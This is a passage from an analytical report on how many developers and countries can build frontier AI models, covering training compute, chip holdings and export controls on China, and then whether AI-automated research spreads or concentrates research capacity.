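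Far fewer developers were near the largest run. The largest on the list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only six of the models with numerical estimates, including Grok-3, used at least a tenth of that, and they came from five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Eight models have no numerical estimate, but all are from OpenAI or Google, which are already counted. Z.ai might be a sixth developer, because Epoch's rough estimate for its GLM-4-Plus is just below the cut-off.

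Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the same five companies had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
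| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

All five are within a factor of three of one another, so the frontier was not a monopoly. Epoch chose to study leading developers, so the table may leave out others at a similar level.

Enough chips exist for more developers to join the five leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and thinks the five together probably used less than half. On those figures, the rest could give several dozen developers a tenth of OpenAI's compute each, but it is spread across many companies, which use much of it for other purposes, such as recommending videos and selecting advertisements. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leaders' share of the world's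 compute to grow, with the largest two or three companies each reaching 15 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027.

Many more companies make general-purpose models of some kind. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That duty applies even to general-purpose models trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP. The full number of companies is higher, because those that had already complied did not receive requests.

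### What has happened to the largest run

In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would have gone from the size of Grok-3 in February 2025 to about eleven times that size by September 2026. But in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run, and it was hardly larger than Grok-3.

Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used. They may also have found better uses for compute than training larger models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reports in late 2024 claimed that larger initial training runs no longer brought sufficient returns, and the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to support this claim.

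If the largest training run has stopped growing, the relative count will rise as other developers train models of that size. The leaders might have moved their compute to experiments or to later stages of training, so the rise alone would not show that research capacity is spreading. Kumar and Manning's forecast is still consistent with the known record, since their interval for the number of models above 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 includes zero.

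### Disagreement about the inputs

Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 is a weighted average. They gave one-quarter of the weight to the historical growth of training compute in the database, 6.3-fold a year, and three-quarters to Dean's forecast of 3.4-fold. But Dean's forecast is for the leading AI company. He expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning applied the product of these two rates to the whole field, so part of their increase in the number of models comes from a forecast that compute will become more concentrated. With 2.25 in place of 3.4, the average would be about 3.3. Stanford HAI reports the same rate for the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, so the true figure may not be far below 4.1.

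Forecasters differed much more in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with estimates by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had modelled when somebody could afford enough compute to train an AI that would transform the economy. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

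| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

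These questions were about when powerful AI might arrive, but the answers also help estimate how many developers could work near the frontier. At the superforecasters' rates, the most expensive training run would still cost only about $300 million in 2050, which hundreds of companies could afford, so the frontier would probably be crowded. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a model that could transform the economy.

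Companies have already reached the level of spending that the superforecasters' figures implied for 2050, since Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Cotra's figure was too high for its date. She had lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and the projections that Woodward and Rogoyski cite put runs of $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027.

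Hadshar reports that both forecasts of hardware operations per dollar were already wrong by 2023, with the superforecasters further off. The forecasts differed partly because the superforecasters were asked about retail prices, while Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third as much. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, although they were answering a narrower question about image recognition. Even their halving time of 1.6 years looks slow, since Epoch AI cites estimates of past progress between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, equivalent to halving the required compute every 5 to 14 months. The long-run rates in the table cannot be checked yet because some extend to 2050 or 2100.

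Since then, the main dispute has been over how high spending can go. In Epoch AI's three scenarios, the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. Epoch first used $300 billion for the middle scenario, but lowered it after estimating how much electricity all the projected training runs would need. Even the $200 billion scenario implies about 50 gigawatts for training alone, half the power Epoch expects AI data centres to have worldwide. If power is that scarce, a larger run for one developer leaves less power for the others.

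### Capable models below the line

The count leaves out some of the strongest followers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although it scored within about ten percentage points of GPT-4o on a general index. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 were also below the threshold. Epoch's twelve developers therefore include Aramco and Inflection but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. Distillation also yields capable small models, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably fall below the threshold.

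Counts also poorly reflect training done after the initial run. Epoch AI's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. EU guidance counts a modified model as new only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and R1 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as V3. A developer could turn an existing model into a much better reasoner without adding to the count. Dean expects leading companies to shift compute from initial training towards later training, artificial data and experiments, which would make the size of one run an even worse measure of a developer's capacity.

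Finally, many of the compute figures are rough estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, the estimate was more than four times too high. The method therefore tends to overestimate compute for models with efficient algorithms, and it can't be used for models that developers never reveal.

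## Which countries can build advanced models

In June 2025 all five developers with training runs near the largest were American. More countries qualify under lower standards, though in an unexpected order. Rates of AI use are a poor guide to research capacity. In the second half of 2025 the United Arab Emirates had the world's highest rate, at 64 per cent, while the United States ranked 24th, at 28.3 per cent, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

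Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* ranks countries by their best models. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) counts the countries where nine large cloud companies keep AI chips, and ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the paper's totals. The table lists these results alongside CNAS's count of national projects.

| Level of capacity | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
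| Using AI | Highest rates of use, early 2026 | UAE 70.1%, Singapore 63.4% | Microsoft |
| Running and adapting models | Countries with AI chips in the nine companies' clouds | 33 | ITPro |
| Having the machines for training | Countries where some of those chips are suitable for training | 24 | ITPro |
| Training from scratch | National projects, June 2026 | 21 | CNAS |
| Approaching the frontier | Countries with a model among the top 200 | 7 | Microsoft |
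| Leading | Country with the best model | United States | Microsoft |

### Counting models

Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The count comes from Epoch AI's database, whose editors choose models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. A model counts toward every country where one of its authors works, so some models are counted more than once. South Korea ranks third mostly because one company, LG AI Research, made four notable models that year.

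Comparing one year's edition with the next can mislead because the editors keep adding older models to the database. The total for 2024 has risen since Stanford HAI first published it, and Stanford's series shows fewer new models in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region. Fudan University, however, quotes earlier figures of 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, and The Next Web (2026) concludes that China's output doubled in 2025 while America's grew modestly.

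Microsoft measures how many months each country's best model lags behind the world's best. *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Campus Technology, 2026) gives the figures, which appear below with Stanford HAI's counts of notable models and of data centres of every kind.

| Country | Months behind | Notable models, 2025 | Data centres, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 50 | 5,427 |
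| China | 5.3 | 30 | 449 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 5 | under 144 |
| France | 7.0 | 1 | 322 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 1 | 523 |
| Canada | 7.8 | 1 | 337 |
| Israel | 11.6 | not listed | under 144 |
| Germany | outside the top 200 | not listed | 529 |

Germany has more data centres than China but no model in Microsoft's top 200. A data centre can be a small building full of ordinary servers, so counting them is a poor way to judge a country's AI capacity. Measuring a country's lag in months can also mislead, because the result depends on a single model. France is less than two months behind China on this measure, although China produced thirty times as many notable models.

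Microsoft sells cloud computing around the world and is a large shareholder in OpenAI, whose GPT-5 was the leading model in this ranking, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI spreads quickly and that OpenAI leads. Its figure for China agrees with other researchers' estimates that Chinese models lag by four to eight months. Those researchers have studied Israeli and Canadian models much less, so the figures for smaller countries are less certain.

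### Where the computers are

Estimates of where AI computing is located agree that the United States has most of it, but they count different things.

- *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers. In March 2025, about 75 per cent was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to trace chips to their destinations. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.
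- Microsoft puts 86 per cent of all data-centre capacity, for AI and everything else, in the two countries together.
- Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu count cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of the 132 regions with AI chips, 26 are in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union.

By the last measure China almost equals the United States, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The supercomputer data, by contrast, understate China's capacity because Chinese owners disclose little, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on computing clusters as lower bounds. Some published totals are too high to count only existing machines. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with the equivalent of 39.7 million H100 chips, more than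 twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates for the whole world, so the figure must include planned clusters.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI compute more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If legal imports and domestically made chips account for about 1.3 million, China has between 9 and 17 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on how much was smuggled.

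By Epoch's figures, all other countries share about 18 per cent, equivalent to roughly 3 million H100s. If those chips were used for nothing else, they could complete more than a hundred training runs the size of GPT-4's every month. These countries therefore have plenty of hardware to train models that would have led in 2023, but the chips are scattered over dozens of countries, mostly used for other work, and often owned by American companies.

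### Owning, hosting and renting

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide control over computing into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They found AI compute in 33 countries, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres run by domestic companies. Their census covers only nine companies, with about 70 per cent of the market, and misses small local providers. Most of the regions in the census depend on Nvidia chips, and even the United States depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip.

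A government that hosts a foreign company's data centre can tax it, regulate it and cut off its electricity, but the company decides who uses the chips. In Stargate UAE, a project announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 builds a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The computers will count towards the UAE's total computing capacity even when an American developer uses them.

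OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting has not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from building frontier models, but they rent from companies in the same country, under the same government.

A developer that rents chips abroad has to satisfy more governments. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, agreed to pay $150 million to lease Nvidia's B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre. A map of computing would have placed those chips in Indonesia, although Moonshot would have used them. Moonshot cancelled the contract after the United States tightened its export rules in November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

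Governments have begun to write these distinctions into law. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which demand more European ownership for more sensitive uses. American companies have responded with products marketed as sovereign. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products give customers more domestic control over data and computing but often rearrange a country's dependencies. A cloud that keeps French data in France, for example, may still run on American chips and software.

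### The rules on selling chips to China

China is the hardest case for every view of how research capacity spreads, because its developers are only months behind even though the United States has restricted their access to chips for four years. The rules have changed often. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025) describe several of the changes in the table.

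| Date | American rule |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars sales of the most powerful AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Also bars the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule would require licences worldwide; the government announces in May that it won't enforce it |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, then allows them again three months later |
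| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for the stronger H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government |
| November 2026 | Extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies use in other countries |

The chips Nvidia modified for China show what the early export rules restricted. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which hampers large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and had to design its software to work around the slow connections. The H20 has only about a seventh of an H100's computing speed but very fast memory, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them.

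Permission to sell H200s to China had less effect than one would expect from the number of licences. Nvidia and its American rival AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips, and the US government approved nearly 880,000, according to documents released by a congressional committee (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). The approved chips would have raised China's stock by more than 40 per cent. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government also had to allow the purchases. Nvidia then took in $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, and has since stopped shipping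 them.

The November rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented computing. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that Chinese companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

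DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been almost three times the threshold. With 760, the most the threshold allows, the final training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. The rule therefore allows enough computing to train a modest model, but not enough for the experiments needed to develop an advanced one. It also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold.

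### Evidence that the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls have made chips scarcer in China. Companies would not have applied for so many H200s, or paid smugglers, if they could have bought equivalent chips at home. Epoch AI found signs of the smuggling in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

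Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, whose leading makers are two Korean companies and an American one. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together these make a ratio of 99 to 1, so Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

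The largest clusters differ almost as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese chips are also harder to use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls their software bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

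Chinese executives have said that the shortage hurts. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that several lowered expectations of overtaking the United States. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned investors that the November rule could slow the next generation of Chinese models. Samsung and TSMC also halted some shipments of chips designed by Chinese companies, because the rule requires licences for those too.

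### Evidence that they did not

The best Chinese models have stayed close to the best American ones. In March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The gap narrowed until early 2025 and has shown no clear trend since. If the export controls had worked as their supporters hoped, it would probably have widened steadily from 2022.

Some Chinese companies say they no longer need American chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* quotes a Huawei manager who claimed in 2025 that domestic chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions, though Huawei has an interest in saying so. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz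 China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as unverified. Even if true, it would show only that domestic training is possible, not that it is as cheap as training on Nvidia's chips.

It is also unclear how much of the shortage comes from the controls. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out Chinese government funds and what large companies spend from their own revenue, but Chinese developers clearly have less money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals.

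The short lag does not prove that the controls failed, because China never had to do without American chips. Its developers used chips stockpiled before 2022, then the H800 and H20, along with smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. The controls made advanced computing more expensive and less convenient, and Chinese developers responded by using it more efficiently and learning from the leaders. Without the controls, they might have been two months behind, or ahead, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

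The November rule is a better test, but its effects will take time to appear. Moonshot's cancelled chips were due to enter use in 2027, so models released before then will mostly reflect computing that developers had already secured. If the lag grows in 2027 and 2028 while American developers publish and release as much as before, computing probably matters more than it has seemed to so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s would have given China more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Relaxing the controls enough to allow that many chips would be just as informative.

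None of the four views alone explains China's progress. Cheap computing does not explain it, because China often could not buy the chips it wanted at any price. Nor did rising costs exclude China, though its budgets were far below American ones. If capabilities simply spread after a delay, a country with a seventh of America's computing and only a threefold annual gain from algorithms would need almost two years to match today's frontier. China's lag is shorter, which copying and its many skilled researchers help explain. But those researchers say they lack chips, so their skill has not fully made up for the shortage.

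### Four smaller entrants

France, South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland have each trained large models from scratch, with very different kinds of backing. The lags in the table are Microsoft's figures from 2025, so they predate some of the models below.

| | France | South Korea | UAE | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers | Mistral AI | LG, SK Telecom, Upstage | Two state-backed institutes in Abu Dhabi | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre |
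| Known funding | €1.7 billion from investors in 2025 | Government programme of about ₩530 billion ($390 million) | $300 million for the foundation behind the Falcon models | CHF 20 million, plus supercomputer time |
| Chips | Nvidia, mostly rented at first | Nvidia, in domestic data centres | Nvidia, rented from Amazon for Falcon 180B | Nvidia, in a public supercomputer |
| Trained from scratch | Yes | Yes, as a condition of the programme | Some models | Yes |
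| Months behind | 7.0 | 5.9 | outside the top 200 | outside the top 200 |

Mistral is a private company founded in 2023 by researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta. The largest investor in its 2025 funding round was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips. Mistral trained its early models partly on computers rented from the American company CoreWeave, and in 2025 it announced a French data centre with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. It trained Mistral Large 3, released that December, from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026. According to the PYMNTS headline about Kimi, Mistral also matches the frontier, but Kimi's results suggest that this can mean doing well in just one field.

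South Korea's government runs a competition to develop AI models. In August 2025 it chose five teams and gave them chips, data and money, planning to drop the weakest at each stage. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its model's vision component used parameters that Alibaba had trained. By then, LG's entry ranked seventh among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. South Korea also has bargaining power because its companies make most of the memory that Nvidia's chips need. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 chips.

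One large training run put the UAE near the top in 2023, but only for a short time. In September of that year, Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's leaderboard of pretrained open models. Its developers trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud, so the country did not need to own a large computer. Two years later, no Emirati model was in Microsoft's top 200. K2 Think, a reasoning model the UAE released in 2025, was built on Alibaba's Qwen, and its successor in January 2026 was built on a model trained in the UAE.

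Switzerland's Apertus is the best evidence that computing alone is not enough to build an advanced model. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The universities trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and nobody restricted their chips. But in its developers' tests of general language ability, it scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year older, while V3 was close to the best models of its time. The comparison is a little unfair because the Swiss team wanted a fully open model and left out data from websites that had opted out of AI training. DeepSeek also had a more efficient design and had already trained several large models, and that experience probably mattered more than Apertus's extra computing.

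### How many countries pursue machine intelligence

The forecasters of the 1990s were right that many countries would try to build advanced AI. Governments on several continents pay for national models. Some fear what would happen if only their rivals had the technology, which is the reason Vinge gave. Others have smaller aims, such as a model that handles their language well, so not all of them are competing for the frontier.

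In 2025, only six countries besides the United States had a model less than a year behind the best one, and most of those six depend on one or two companies. South Korea would drop off the list if LG and a few domestic rivals stopped building models. Stanford HAI puts European governments' AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 at about $3.7 billion, an amount that private investors in the United States put into AI every five days in 2025. Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

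Export rules now limit who can buy advanced AI chips. The old forecasts assumed that anyone with enough money could buy a computer, which was nearly true for most of computing's history. All four smaller entrants use chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one makes. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence to send such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because the American government suspects that some would end up in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the UAE also need a licence, except between companies that the American government has already approved.

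The five countries' rule has an exception for customers with headquarters in the United States. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Singapore without a licence for each shipment of chips, while a Singaporean company has to apply. Falling prices do not change this. A country in Singapore's position can still rent computing from the American company's local data centre, which may be enough to train a regional language model.

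## Whether automated research will spread capacity or concentrate it

AI systems now do part of the research at leading AI companies, and a university or small country that cannot buy many chips can still rent these systems. Their use could spread research capacity or concentrate it.

Automated research might spread capacity because experienced researchers are hard to hire, so a small group would gain a great deal from AI systems that did the same work cheaply. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. But automated research might also concentrate capacity, because AI researchers run on chips. A company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many AI researchers, so a small group with excellent people would lose its one advantage.

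### How far labour can replace compute

Comparing these arguments requires a production function for research, which Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998. A common form is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

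When σ is above 1, a group with little compute can make up for much of the shortage with labour, for example by designing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon have more ideas than they can test.

Suppose a leading company has 100 units of compute and 100 researchers, while a small laboratory has 100 equally good researchers but only one unit of compute. Compute and labour have equal weight in research effort. The table gives the laboratory's research effort as a percentage of the company's in three situations. In the first, neither has any AI researchers. In the second, each can hire 1,000 AI researchers from a supplier at a negligible price. In the third, each runs them on its own chips, so the company has 1,000 and the laboratory has 10.

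| Elasticity of substitution | People only | Both hire 1,000 AI researchers | AI researchers in proportion to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (easy) | 35% | 73% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 (hard) | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Cheap AI labour helps the laboratory catch up only in the top row, and only if it can hire as many AI researchers as the company can. If the number each can hire depends on its chips, the laboratory falls further behind in every row. As AI researchers come to outnumber people, every figure in the last column approaches 1 per cent, which is the laboratory's compute as a share of the company's. In the bottom row, the laboratory falls further behind even when both hire the same number, because only the company has enough compute to test so many researchers' ideas.

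The cost of AI labour is not yet negligible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher uses more than $600 a day, at customer prices, of coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks). Each researcher in the top tenth uses more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, a university group of ten would pay at least $1.5 million to match the median and $17.5 million to match the heaviest users. Prices could also stop falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis that found demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce them.

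### Two estimates that disagree

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with a roughly sixfold rise in the companies' compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute can easily replace each other.

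But the companies may have bought more compute because their models were growing and researchers needed larger experiments to learn anything useful. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. Compute got cheaper over the period, but the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

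The table shows how the two estimates change with the sample and method.

| Sample or method | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second version gives more consistent results, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. If the true ratio changed much, both estimates could be wrong. The first version isn't secure either, since one reasonable change to the price data moves σ below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with Tom Cunningham and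 others, calls the findings inconclusive.

Both versions could be partly right, because groups do different kinds of research. A company trying to improve the largest models may need experiments at nearly the same scale, while a university studying small models does not. Labour could then replace compute fairly well below the frontier but poorly at the frontier.

### What AI systems contributed in 2026

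Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is level AL4 on Anthropic's own scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents worked on the company's main internal platform at any one time. If the number of agents rises in proportion to compute, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute could run about 3,000.

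Anthropic measures itself in the index, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it used internal records such as Slack messages. The index measures who does the work, not how much faster the work goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the speed had doubled.

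In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

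OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments each than before, but the company had more compute too, so it is unclear how much the agents helped. An episode in August suggests that compute remained scarce. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the use of chips for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because the work they moved onto the freed chips made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

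Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do an entire research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

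The two Opus agents did all the engineering without help but showed poor research judgement. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Both Opus agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have made their papers acceptable.

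This test covered only two research questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

For now, agents seem most useful to a small group for engineering work, and universities often lack engineers. OpenAI's staff find agents very good at fixing problems in the company's research infrastructure, and one team there has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. But a group that uses agents still needs people who can choose a good question and recognise a poor answer.

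The need for people also limits the leaders. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If people have to do a tenth of the work, even agents that finish the rest instantly can make the whole process at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a model in which better AI gets more research out of each unit of compute and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. While that share is large, a small group with excellent researchers has an advantage that a richer rival cannot get by buying chips. The advantage shrinks as AI learns to do those tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it doesn't show whether the small group would have enough chips to use its talent.

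### Whether the feedback sustains itself

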